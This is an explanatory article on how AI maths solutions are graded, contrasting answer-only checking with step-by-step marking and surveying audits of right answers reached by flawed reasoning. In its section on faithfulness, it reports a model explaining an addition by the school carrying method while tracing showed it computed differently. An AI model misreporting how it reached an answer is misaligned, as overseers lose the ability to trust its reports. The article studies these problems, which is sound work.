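# Right answers from flawed reasoning: what should count as correct when people grade AI maths solutions

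## Why a right answer does not settle whether the reasoning is right

A solution to a maths problem can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In a familiar example, a pupil simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom, which leaves 1/4. The answer is correct, but striking out digits is not a rule of arithmetic. Striking out the 2s in 12/24 also leaves 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2.

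Algebra shows how lucky the pupil was. Write the numerator as 10a + b and the denominator as 10b + c, where b is the shared digit. Cancelling b gives the right value only if (10a + b)/(10b + c) = a/c, which simplifies to c(9a + b) = 10ab. For 16/64, where a = 1, b = 6 and c = 4, both sides equal 60. Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists exactly four proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators for which this works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A teacher who set only those four and checked only the answers would give the pupil full marks.

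People who test language models on mathematics are often in that teacher's position. A current model usually writes out a series of steps before it gives an answer, and researchers call these steps its chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. The problem asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, uses the Pythagorean theorem to get 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Each step follows from the ones before it, but a marker who looked only at "30 cm" could not tell whether the steps were sound.

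### Why benchmarks compare only the final answer

A benchmark is a set of problems and a procedure for scoring a model on them. In mathematics, the procedure usually ignores the steps of a solution. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, which introduced Google's Minerva models, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) state that a solution is correct if its final answer matches the reference answer, whatever the quality of the chain of thought before it. They compared answers with an algebra program that could recognise 1/√3 and √3/3 as the same number.

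People grade by final answer mostly because it is cheaper and faster. The Minerva team drew 256 solutions from one of its models for each of the 5,000 test questions in MATH, a collection of school competition problems. At five minutes each, a person would need more than 100,000 hours to read all 1.28 million solutions, whereas a program can compare the final answers without a human reader. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, a paper about what this method misses, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that it is cheap and fully automatic.

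Final answers are also more objective to mark, because two people will agree on whether an answer matches the correct one but may well disagree about whether a step needed more justification. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, rates human grading as the most reliable method for written proofs but adds that it scales badly. Language models can do the grading instead, but they have biases, such as a preference for their own output. Final-answer marking therefore persists, and six of the twelve benchmarks that the paper adds to the platform still use it, although the strongest models now score near the maximum on the easier contests of this type.

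Developers use the same check in training, rewarding a model whenever its answer matches the reference. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) call this an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning, because a model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or errors that happen to cancel out.

Checking only the final answer can still be reasonable. The distinction drawn in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) seems right. Feedback on outcomes is enough when the final answer is easy to verify and the only goal is a low rate of wrong answers, while feedback on the steps is worth collecting when errors in the steps matter. For example, the number 30 is enough for someone buying edging for a triangular flower bed, but a student who will meet a different triangle tomorrow needs the method.

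### Two keys and four kinds of solution

To score solutions, or the people who grade them, an experimenter needs a ground truth, which is a set of verdicts to treat as correct. Two obvious ways to make one are an answer key and a process key. An answer key counts a solution as correct if its final answer matches the reference. A process key also requires the reasoning to pass a stated rule. A process key takes much more work, since somebody has to read the steps, and its verdicts are open to dispute in a way that an answer key's are not.

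The difference between the keys shows up in one cell of a two-by-two table.

| | Reasoning sound | Reasoning flawed |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | Correct under both keys | False-positive solution: correct under the answer key, incorrect under the process key |
| **Answer wrong** | Nearly empty | Incorrect under both keys |

The bottom-left cell, for valid reasoning with a wrong answer, is nearly empty because valid steps from true premises always lead to a true conclusion. A wrong answer therefore implies an error somewhere in the solution, even if the solver only miscopied the result onto the last line. The few exceptions occur when the reference answer is wrong, the problem is ambiguous or missing a condition, or the grading software fails to recognise a correct answer in an unusual form.

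That argument works in only one direction. Sound reasoning leads to a right answer, but a right answer can also come from flawed reasoning, just as pavement can be wet without rain. So, unless the problem or the reference answer is faulty, a mismatch with the answer key is good evidence that the reasoning is flawed, while a match is much weaker evidence that it is sound. Even with better comparison software, an answer key cannot separate the two cells in the top row, because the comparison uses only the final answer, which is the same in both.

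### The false-positive rate

Solutions with a right answer but flawed reasoning (false positives, in the top-right cell) matter more when they are more common. The usual measure is the false-positive rate, which Lewkowycz and colleagues defined as the number of false positives divided by the number of solutions with a right answer. They put it at about 8% for one Minerva model on MATH. Wang and colleagues use the same definition.

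Suppose a model writes 200 solutions and 150 of them end in the right answer. Its accuracy under the answer key is 150/200, or 75%. Readers then go through those 150 and find that 30 rest on flawed reasoning. The false-positive rate is 30/150, or 20%. Only 120 of the 200 solutions pass the process key, so accuracy falls to 60%. The general relation is

accuracy under the process key = accuracy under the answer key × (1 − false-positive rate),

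which here gives 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60.

The count of 30 false-positive solutions depends on how strictly the readers grade. If ten of those solutions only left out a justification, readers using a more forgiving rule would count 20 and report a rate of 13% for the same solutions.

The name "false-positive rate" is unfortunate because it has two other related meanings. One comes from ordinary statistics, where the denominator is the number of cases that are truly negative. In the example, 80 solutions have flawed reasoning (30 with right answers and 50 with wrong ones), so a statistician who treated the answer key as a test for sound reasoning would report 30/80, or 37.5%. The maths papers measure something closer to what statisticians call a false discovery rate.

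"False positive" can also mean a grader's mistake. When Shao and colleagues write that language models have high false-positive rates, they mean that the models, acting as judges, often declare invalid proofs valid. "False acceptance" is a clearer name for this. If a grader reads the 80 flawed solutions and passes 12, its false acceptance rate is 12/80, or 15%. This rate doesn't determine the share of right answers in the batch that rest on bad reasoning, which is 20%, or vice versa. A perfect grader would accept no flawed solutions, but 30 of the 150 right answers would still rest on bad reasoning.

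### Slips, gaps and fatal errors

Whether a solution counts as flawed depends on what kinds of fault the rule forbids. The triangle problem can illustrate three of them.

- A slip is a local mistake that the rest of the argument does not depend on, as when a solver restates the longer leg as 21 cm and then calculates with the correct 12.
- A gap is a step that may be true but has no justification in the text, as when a solver announces that the third side is 13 cm and moves on.
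- A fatal error is a false or invalid step on which the conclusion depends, as when a solver claims that the hypotenuse is always 1 cm longer than the longer leg.

The last solver also gets a hypotenuse of 13 and a perimeter of 30. The invented rule even works on a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, but it fails on legs of 6 and 8, where it gives 9 instead of 10. Like the 16/64 pupil, this solver reached a right answer by a method that doesn't work in general.

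A solution with a fatal error fails under almost any grading rule, but rules differ on minor errors and gaps. Wang and colleagues, for instance, let their readers overlook minor errors that did not affect the answer but told them to fail a solution that skipped essential steps. Shao and colleagues give half marks for minor errors and omitted details, and nothing for a gap they consider critical.

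### A valid argument and a true report

Complaints about "the reasoning" in a solution can raise two different questions, which people often confuse without noticing. One is whether the written argument is valid, meaning that its steps establish the answer. The other is whether the text is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model actually computed the answer.

An AI model can reach a right answer by one method and explain it with another. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports tracing the internal activity of one of them as it added 36 and 59. The model ran two paths in parallel, one roughly estimating the sum and the other working out the last digit exactly, and then combined them to get 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. That is a valid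 way to add 36 and 59, but it is not what the researchers found the model doing. A maths teacher should accept the explanation, but someone who wants to know how the model works should not rely on it.

The pupil with the sixes is the reverse case. If he writes "I cancelled the sixes", he is honestly reporting an invalid argument. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for faithfulness, recognises that a chain of thought can truthfully represent flawed reasoning, and that a factually correct chain can still misreport how the model got to its answer.

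Barez and colleagues set out four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. The steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the text must not leave out a critical cause, and the steps must be sound by the normal standards of correct reasoning. They concede that the fourth is not strictly required, since a chain of thought can accurately describe bad reasoning, yet they call all four jointly necessary. For judging mathematics, it is simpler to treat soundness separately, as a question about the argument alone.

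Some written solutions are both bad arguments and poor reports of the model's computation. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides without mentioning the change. With legs of 5 and 12, a reader who followed the text literally would get 5 + 12 + 16 = 33. The model's answer is right, so the 13 must have come from somewhere other than the written calculation. A grader can establish that the argument is bad from the text alone.

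It is useful to keep faithfulness and validity separate because they are tested differently. To test faithfulness, researchers have to experiment on the model, for example by planting a hint in the prompt to see whether the explanation mentions it, or by tracing activity inside the network, as Anthropic did. To test validity, someone who knows enough mathematics has to read the solution carefully. Audits that count false-positive solutions, and experiments that ask people to grade them, are about validity. A false-positive rate, whether high or low, therefore does not show whether models explain faithfully how they compute or conceal it.

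### When the answer key grades the grader

An experimenter who scores graders against the answer key will mark careful readers down. A grader who reads every line of the 200 solutions from before would pass the 120 sound ones and fail both the 50 with wrong answers and the 30 that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Her verdicts all match the process key, but under the answer key those 30 are false rejections and her accuracy is 170/200, or 85%.

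A second grader skips the steps and compares each final answer with the reference. He scores 100% under the answer key. Under the process key he has wrongly accepted 30 solutions, so his accuracy drops to 85%. The choice of key reverses the ranking of the two graders, and the answer key ranks the careless one higher. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a test set of solutions that have valid answers but deliberately broken reasoning, so that a grader who only checks the answer gets them wrong.

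## Counting flawed solutions by hand, from Minerva to open models

The most direct way to measure a false-positive rate is to have people read solutions with right answers and count the flawed ones. Three teams did this between 2022 and 2025. They used different problems and different definitions of a flaw, and some of their samples are so small that one or two solutions can change the rate by several percentage points.

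### Flaws by difficulty level

The 8% figure for Minerva comes from an audit of the middle-sized model in the family, which has 62 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Lewkowycz and colleagues picked 100 random questions from MATH, 20 from each of its five difficulty levels. They generated one solution to each at zero temperature, a setting at which the model always chooses the most likely next piece of text. Then they read the solutions themselves, looking for right answers with incomplete or incorrect reasoning.

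| MATH difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | under 5% | 10% | under 5% | 15% | 30% | 8% |

The average is lower than the plain mean of the five levels, which is 11% if the two "under 5%" entries are zeros. The team weighted each level by how often the model got the right answer there, and the model solved fewer of the hardest problems, so the 30% counts for less.

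The paper doesn't report how many of the 20 solutions at each level had right answers. Its rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that all 20 did. If so, the team sampled only from questions the model had answered correctly, since it solved just 27.6% of MATH in one attempt. The flawed solutions would then number 0, 2, 0, 3 and 6 at levels 1 to 5. Six out of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 54%, and zero out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%. The rise from the easy levels to the hardest is probably real, but the dip at level 3 could easily be chance.

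### Two readers for every solution

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind, reports a much larger audit. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. The researchers used different methods to make ten versions of a system based on a 70-billion-parameter model. For each version, they collected 200 problems on which its final answer was right, and two people marked each solution.

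The team screened candidate annotators with four test solutions on which three of the researchers had agreed. Candidates had to find the first major mistake in at least three of the four, and only 21 of 91 passed. Annotators saw the problem, the reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. The instructions defined such a step as "a step where the information expressed is incorrect", or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution.

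Read literally, this rule penalises a slip such as a miscopied number, even if nothing else in the solution depends on it, because the number is incorrect information. It doesn't penalise a missing step, because leaving out a step doesn't state anything incorrect.

The paper's name for the false-positive rate is the trace error rate. The ten versions differed in three respects:

- The model began either with five worked examples in its prompt or with training on human-written solutions.
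- Some versions then had further training that rewarded either right final answers or high marks from a scorer, meaning a second model that rates solutions. One kind of scorer had learned from final answers alone and another from human labels on individual steps.
- For each problem the model wrote 96 solutions, and the system chose one of them by majority vote on the answer or with the help of a scorer.

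| Starting point | Further training rewarded | Choice among 96 solutions | Flawed, average of two readers | Flawed according to both readers | Flawed according to at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in prompt | Right answers | Vote | 19.8% | 7.9% | 31.7% |
| Examples in prompt | Right answers | Answer-trained scorer | 12.4% | 2.1% | 22.8% |
| Examples in prompt | Answer-trained scorer's marks | Answer-trained scorer | 5.5% | 2.6% | 8.4% |
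| Human solutions | None | Vote | 11.4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Human solutions | None | Answer-trained scorer | 4.4% | 0.6% | 8.3% |
| Human solutions | None | Step-trained scorer | 3.5% | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| Human solutions | Right answers | Vote | 12.1% | 4.6% | 19.6% |
| Human solutions | Right answers | Answer-trained scorer | 3.7% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| Human solutions | Answer-trained scorer's marks | Answer-trained scorer | 3.4% | 0.0% | 6.8% |
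| Human solutions | Step-trained scorer's marks | Step-trained scorer | 3.8% | 0.5% | 7.1% |

Some of these differences almost disappear under an answer key. The version in the top row and the one that learned only from human solutions and chose by vote gave wrong answers at nearly the same rate, 23.5% and 22.3%, so their accuracy under the answer key is 76.5% and 77.7%. Multiplying each by the share of right answers with sound reasoning gives about 61% and 69% under the process key, which widens the gap from about one point to more than seven.

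The last two columns of the table show how often the two readers disagreed. In the top row, both readers called 7.9% of the solutions flawed, while at least one reader did so for 31.7%. They therefore disagreed on about three solutions for every one that both failed. In the version with the lowest average, the readers did not fail any of the same solutions. The paper reports a lot of noise in these rates, so it would be a mistake to rank the versions between 3.4% and 5.5%.

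Across the audit, the readers agreed 87% of the time on whether a whole solution was correct. However, most solutions passed, and two people who pass nearly everything will agree often even if they disagree on the hard cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely, and here it was only 0.34. On solutions that the team had collected for training, many of which had wrong answers, annotators agreed on the first bad step 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. Those figures are a little inflated because the team had already dropped four annotators who agreed poorly with the others. Still, the paper's explanation for the gap is plausible: a solution with a wrong answer usually contains an obvious mistake, while a fault in a solution with a right answer can be subtle.

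Some of the flagged faults are obvious. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly gets six masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by two and answers 12. In another problem, water enters a boat at 0.2 litres per foot rowed. The model calls this 0.2 litres per second, works out 80 × 0.2 as 1.6, and still gives the correct answer of 16.

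Other flags look doubtful. The paper prints five randomly chosen solutions that annotators had marked as flawed, and says its authors would have passed one of them, a solution to a problem about fish in which the annotator had objected to a blank line before the answer. A second flagged step calculates that 60 cookies at $0.10 each cost $6, and its only visible oddity is a string of stray decimal digits from the calculator. Annotators clearly failed some sound work, but five solutions are too few to estimate how often.

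### Four types of error and an exemption

Wang and colleagues gave their annotators a more detailed rule and studied newer models that anyone can download. They tested three of Meta's general-purpose Llama models (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters) and three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models, which specialise in mathematics (1.5, 7 and 72 billion). The annotators read solutions to problems from three sources of increasing difficulty: 100 random problems from MATH; all 90 problems from the 2022 to 2024 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students; and 100 random problems from Omni-MATH, a collection at the level of mathematical Olympiads.

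Annotators had to count a solution with a correct final answer as a false positive if it contained any of four types of error. The paper gives an example of each.

- A *jump in reasoning* leaves out essential steps or calculations. The largest Llama model answered an AIME problem about subsets with seven headed steps, such as deriving a formula and simplifying it, but carried out none of them. It then gave the correct answer, 245. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess would rarely succeed, yet nothing in the text shows where the number came from.
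- A *logical error* may be a misapplied theorem, a contradiction or an unjustified assumption. One problem asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. A Qwen model assumed that the expression equals 1, −1 and 1 at the start, middle and end of that range, which gives 8x² − 8x + 1 and a total of 17. It checked that this expression satisfies the condition. That shows that 17 is possible, but not that nothing larger is.
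- A *calculation error* is a mistake in arithmetic or algebra. A Qwen model needed the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 and wrote that the sum is about 3.318. It is about 3.847. Both numbers start with 3, so the answer came out right.
- A *conceptual error* is a misreading of a theorem, a concept or the problem. Asked for the last digit of a number defined as a tower of exponents, 24 raised to the 24th power and so on for 24 levels, a Qwen model used a tower only a few levels high. The last digit is 6 for both towers.

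The exemption for minor errors that did not affect the answer is hard to apply, because if a solution's answer is right, none of its errors affected the answer. For example, an annotator could fairly have excused the wrong decimal, but the paper presents it as a flaw. This is presumably because the conclusion depends on that number, and the error fell after the decimal point only by luck.

Wang and colleagues added two instructions in the published version of the paper. First, annotators were to treat a solution as valid if the model corrected any mistakes it made. The second instruction covered newer models that write a long chain of thought before a separate answer section, which the paper examines only briefly. Annotators judged only the answer section for these models, so a model could reason badly in its chain of thought and still pass if its final solution was valid.

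On the AIME problems, the general-purpose models had much higher false-positive rates than the mathematical ones, whether they scored higher or lower against the answer key. Even the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, mainly because the Llama model produced more jumps in reasoning and logical errors. An audit that allowed jumps in reasoning might therefore have found a smaller difference between the two families.

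The largest Qwen model had a higher false-positive rate on harder problem sets, the same pattern as in the Minerva audit. The samples are again small. If a model gets a third of the 90 AIME problems right, there are only 30 solutions to judge, and each flawed one adds more than three percentage points to the model's false-positive rate.

### What repeated sampling lets through

In the examples so far, people read one solution per problem, even where a system chose it from many. Researchers also report pass@k, a generous measure that counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts ends in the right answer. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva model scored 27.6% on MATH with a single attempt, 43.4% when taking the most common answer from 256 attempts, and 84.5% on pass@256.

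Pass@k is more exposed to flawed solutions than majority voting because a single lucky attempt is enough. Suppose that a model never solves a certain problem by sound reasoning but stumbles on the right answer in one attempt out of 100. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 256 succeeds is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92%.

Pass@256 would nearly always count the problem as solved, but a majority vote almost never would, because the right answer would need more votes than any wrong one, and a wrong answer given in 5% of the attempts would beat it. Lewkowycz and colleagues give this weakness of pass@k as one reason for preferring single attempts and majority votes as their main measures.

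To find out how much of the 84.5% was luck, the team looked for the problems most likely to have been solved by luck. About 2,000 problems counted as solved under pass@256 but not under majority voting, and for 270 of those, exactly one of the 256 attempts reached the right answer. The team read 25 of these solutions, judged 11 (44%) correct and sorted the rest into four groups.

Four solutions reached the right answer by a wrong method. In one, the task was to count the whole numbers from 25 to 250 that are not perfect cubes. Four of the 226 numbers are cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), so the answer is 222. The model treated 25³ and 250³ as the first and last cubes in the list, took their logarithms, rounded these to 4 and 7, and calculated that there were 7 − 4 + 1 = 4 cubes. In another, the task was to name the weekday on which a man would next both water and feed his cacti. The model used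 a gap of 90 days instead of the correct 180. Ninety days after a Tuesday is a Monday, but after more confused steps the model gave the right answer, Sunday, which is not very surprising luck when there are only seven possible answers.

Four more solutions had the right idea with a minor mistake, and two involved a diagram that the model could only have understood by interpreting drawing code. The team thought the remaining four had correct reasoning but did not explain their steps, which would lose marks in a proper grading.

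The team then took the rate of flawed solutions to be about 30% for the 41% of problems that only pass@256 had counted as solved, and 8% for the 43% that majority voting had solved too. The corrected score is

43% × 0.92 + 41% × 0.70 ≈ 39.6% + 28.7% ≈ 68%.

The paper's appendix gives 65% as the total of this sum, but the terms add up to 68%, the figure in the main text. The team treats 68% as a lower limit because the 25 solutions came from the problems on which the model was least reliable. Another reason to think the figure is low is that when a majority of attempts reach the right answer and one of them is flawed, others are probably sound, and pass@k requires only one sound solution.

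The 30% figure is less certain than the arithmetic. The three groups the paper labels as false positives contain ten of the 25 solutions, or 40%. Leaving out the two diagram problems reduces the count to eight, or 32%, which may be where "roughly 30%" comes from, though the paper doesn't explain it. Repeating the calculation with other counting rules, while keeping the 8% fixed, shows how much the result depends on the rule.

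| What counts as flawed | Flawed solutions out of 25 | Corrected pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong method only | 4 | 74% |
| Wrong method or minor mistake | 8 | 67% |
| The above and the diagram problems | 10 | 64% |
| The above and unexplained steps | 14 | 58% |

The labels are also open to question. People checking for flawed reasoning missed the error in one solution, which the paper prints as an example of correct but unexplained reasoning. The problem is to evaluate sin(arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5) × sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4). The model adds and subtracts the numbers inside the arcsines to get 0.9 and 0.1, then multiplies these to get 0.09. Like the 16/64 trick, this reaches the right answer by an invalid method. Arcsines do not combine that way, and the true factors are about 0.805 and 0.112. Their product is also 0.09 because sin(x + y) × sin(x − y) always equals sin²x − sin²y, which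 here is 0.5² − 0.4², or (0.5 + 0.4)(0.5 − 0.4).

Wang and colleagues returned to repeated sampling with methods that choose one solution from many, as a real system has to. In the simplest, best-of-N, the model writes N solutions and a scorer picks the one it rates highest. A variant adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. They also tried two kinds of tree search, which build a solution step by step while a scorer judges the partial results. With each method, more sampling generally raised accuracy, whether solutions were graded by answer key or by hand. The gap between the two measures persisted throughout, and Wang and colleagues conclude that sampling does little to fix it.

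A gap can persist while the false-positive rate falls. If accuracy rose from 50% to 70% under the answer key and from 45% to 65% under the human reading, the gap would stay at five percentage points, but the false-positive rate would fall from 10% to about 7%. Even then, extra sampling would have left the same number of flawed solutions among the model's right answers.

Researchers sometimes treat pass@N (the same measure as pass@k) as a ceiling, the score a model could reach if a perfect scorer always found a right solution when there was one. For the largest Qwen model on AIME, pass@N was far above best-of-N when solutions were graded by the answer key alone. The gap was much smaller after human readers removed the flawed solutions. Much of the apparent room for improvement therefore came from right answers with flawed reasoning, which a careful scorer should not pick.

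### Whether language models could do the reading

Reading solutions by hand is slow, so Wang and colleagues tested whether language models could do it instead. They assembled 453 human-labelled solutions to the AIME and MATH problems and asked the largest Llama and Qwen models from the audit, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o, to judge each one. They prompted the models to examine every step, ignore minor errors that did not affect the validity of the answer, and reply only "True" or "False".

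The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the solutions the model flagged that annotators had also called flawed. Recall is the share of the solutions annotators had called flawed that the model also flagged. For example, if annotators found 40 flawed solutions and a model flagged 30, of which 20 were among the 40, its precision would be 20/30 and its recall 20/40. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which is about 0.57 in this example.

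The open models struggled to find the flawed solutions, and GPT-4o did not reach a satisfactory score either. The models were scored against the annotators' labels, so some of their apparent mistakes may have been disagreements over borderline cases. DeepMind's two readers had many such disagreements. The models' poor results explain why the rest of the audit relied on people.

### Which rates can be compared

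Comparisons are safest within one audit, where the same rule applies to every solution. It is fair to compare Minerva's hardest problems with its easier ones, or Llama with Qwen on AIME. We can learn very little about the two models by comparing Minerva's 8% with the 3.4% in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, because the 3.4% comes from much easier problems, from solutions that a scorer had picked out of 96, and from paid annotators who had a reference solution. Audits also use different rules. DeepMind's definition of a major mistake doesn't mention missing steps, which Wang and colleagues treat as one of their four types of error, while Wang and colleagues excuse minor errors that DeepMind's definition would count.

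Even under a single rule, overall false-positive rates can be misleading when comparing a weak model with a strong one. Each rate covers only the problems that the model got right, and the stronger model gets harder problems right. Suppose that Minerva improved until it had equally many right answers at all five difficulty levels, while its false-positive rate at each level stayed the same. Based on Minerva's own figures, its overall rate would rise from 8% to about 11%, though its reasoning had not become worse at any level. It would be fairer to compare two models on problems that both got right, or at least level by level.

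The same limitation makes it risky to apply any of these rates to current systems. The Minerva and DeepMind models date from 2022, and Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Math from 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, as well as GPT-4o. A current model will get the right answer to many problems that Minerva could not solve, and Minerva's 8% does not cover those problems.

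## Competition problems marked as proofs rather than answers

A strict marker of proofs accepts neither the missing steps that DeepMind's rule allowed nor the minor errors that Wang and colleagues allowed. Every step has to follow from what came before, and a solution fails if it reaches a true result without proving it. In 2025, two teams applied this standard to competition problems whose answers are easy to check. For most of the models they tested, at least half of the solutions with right answers failed.

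### Half of the right answers

For *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 204 problems, of which 58 require a proof and 146 require an answer. They took 86 from the preliminary contest of the China Mathematical Olympiad, 62 from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and 56 from Nvidia's OpenMathReasoning dataset, which took them from the olympiad section of an online forum.

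Two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions. Their developers had trained both with rewards for right answers. The prompts asked for complete reasoning steps as well as an answer. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience consulted the reference solution as they graded the reasoning, and three of them reviewed each label in turn.

Reasoning is correct under the annotation rule only if each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, with no gaps, invalid operations or unjustified conclusions. The team tells automatic judges more bluntly to mark a solution wrong if it contains any calculation error or logical flaw.

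| | China preliminary | IMO | OpenMathReasoning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems that ask for an answer | 59 | 31 | 56 | 146 |
| Right answer | 52 (88.1%) | 13 (41.9%) | 52 (92.9%) | 117 (80.1%) |
| Reasoning judged sound | 28 (47.5%) | 0 (0%) | 30 (53.6%) | 58 (39.7%) |
| Implied false-positive rate | 46% | 100% | 42% | 50% |

The paper gives the third row only as percentages, but the counts follow from them. The overall false-positive rate is

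1 − 39.7/80.1 ≈ 50%,

or 59 of the 117 right answers. This assumes that all 58 sound solutions ended in the right answer, which valid reasoning normally does. If the graders had passed three solutions with wrong answers, only 55 of the 117 would be sound and the rate would be 53%, so the assumption can only make the rate too low.

With 117 solutions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 59%. None of the 13 IMO solutions was sound, but a sample that small is compatible with a true share of up to 25%. The table also pools the two models, so it can't show whether one reasoned better than the other. The paper's text reports flaws in 57.7% of the OpenMathReasoning sample, while its table gives 57.7% as the share of right answers with *sound* reasoning. The counts (30 sound out of 52) match the table.

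### What the graders objected to

The graders sorted flawed solutions into five categories: guessing, circular reasoning, errors in handling inequalities, calculation errors, and other logical fallacies. Guessing included generalising from a few examples or assuming a convenient form for the answer. The last category made up 59.8% of the main errors and guessing 34.1%, which leaves about 6% for the other three.

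One problem from the Chinese contest shows how such a guess can work. A function f has f(0) = 1008, and for every real x it satisfies

f(x + 4) − f(x) ≤ 2(x + 1) and f(x + 12) − f(x) ≥ 6(x + 5).

The task is to find f(2016)/2016. The model assumed that f is quadratic, compared coefficients, and got f(x) = x²/4 − x/2 + 1008. This gives 504, the correct answer.

The problem's conditions do not require f to be quadratic. Adding sin(πx/2) to the model's function gives another function that meets them all, because the extra term is 0 at x = 0 and repeats every 4 units. The two functions agree at 2016 only because 2016 is a multiple of 4, and they differ by 1 at 2017.

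A proof can do without the assumption. Using the first condition at x, x + 4 and x + 8 and adding the results gives

f(x + 12) − f(x) ≤ 2(x + 1) + 2(x + 5) + 2(x + 9) = 6(x + 5).

The second condition requires the same difference to be at least 6(x + 5) as well, so it must equal 6(x + 5). Going from 0 to 2016 takes 168 steps of 12, which together add 1,015,056 to the starting value of 1008. So f(2016) = 1,016,064 and the ratio f(2016)/2016 is 504, whatever kind of function f is.

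Solutions also fail under this rule for harmless errors. In another problem, a station has four passwords and each week picks one at random from the three it didn't use the week before. It uses password A in week 1, and the task is to find the probability that it uses A in week 7. The model worked through the weeks correctly and got 61/243. It then checked this with a general formula, but wrote a plus sign instead of a minus and lost another minus sign while evaluating it, so the check also gave 61/243. The graders failed the solution. These errors are slips, because the model had already established the answer, and Wang and colleagues' exemption for minor errors would probably have covered them.

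Some of the labels are debatable too. In a triangle problem, the paper marks only the last line as wrong, where the model simplifies 5(x − 3)/(x − 5) to 3. But several lines earlier, the model had used a height of 0 instead of 4 for one corner. This put another corner on the bisector of the angle at A, which is impossible in a real triangle. The solution should fail either way, but the category shares are probably less reliable than the overall count.

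### Inequalities as questions with checkable answers

A typical inequality problem states a result and asks for a proof, so there is no final answer to compare. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) rewrote such problems in two ways so that they have final answers. For example, the original problem might be to prove that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for all positive a and b. A bound question asks for the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) always holds, which is 2. A relation question puts a blank between a + b and 2√(ab) and offers six options: ≤, ≥, =, <, > and "none of the above".

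The test set of the team's benchmark, IneqMath, has 96 bound questions and 104 relation questions. IMO-level medallists wrote these questions for the benchmark to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training. The prompt asked each model to solve the problem with clear, rigorous and logically sound steps.

One language model compared the final answers, and four others, which the team calls judges, each checked the steps for one kind of fault.

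- The toy case judge looked for general conclusions drawn from particular values.
- The logical gap judge looked for important steps without a justification.
- The numerical approximation judge looked for rounded decimals used in place of exact values.
- The numerical computation judge turned the arithmetic into short programs and ran them.

A solution counted as fully correct only if its answer was right and all four judges passed it.

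The team compared the judges with human labels on 80 solutions. The toy case judge agreed with 91% of the labels, the logical gap and approximation judges with 96% each, and the computation judge with only 71%. The paper reports an average F1 score of 0.93, but that includes the answer checker, which was perfect. The four step judges alone average 0.91. Even that is probably a little high, because the team chose the model behind each judge by its results on development solutions like these.

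The paper prints some of the judges' mistakes, including one on a false-positive solution. The problem asks for the smallest C such that x(x − y)(z − x) ≤ C whenever x, y and z lie between 0 and 1. The solution sets y and z to 1, supposedly without loss of generality, which leaves −x(1 − x)². This expression ranges from −4/27 to 0, so the solution's reasoning implies C = 0, but its final answer is 4/27. That happens to be correct, because the original expression reaches its maximum of 4/27 at x = 2/3, y = 0 and z = 1. The logical gap judge passed the solution for showing all the steps of the calculus.

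### From answer accuracy to full-solution accuracy

The table shows results for eight of the 29 models the team tested, and the false-positive rate calculated from each pair of scores. Calculating these rates requires no assumption about solutions with sound reasoning but wrong answers, because the stricter score counts only solutions with the right answer.

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and all four checks passed | Implied false-positive rate |
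|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 9.5% | 85% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.5% | 5.0% | 90% |
| QwQ-32B | 49.5% | 2.0% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% | 92% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |

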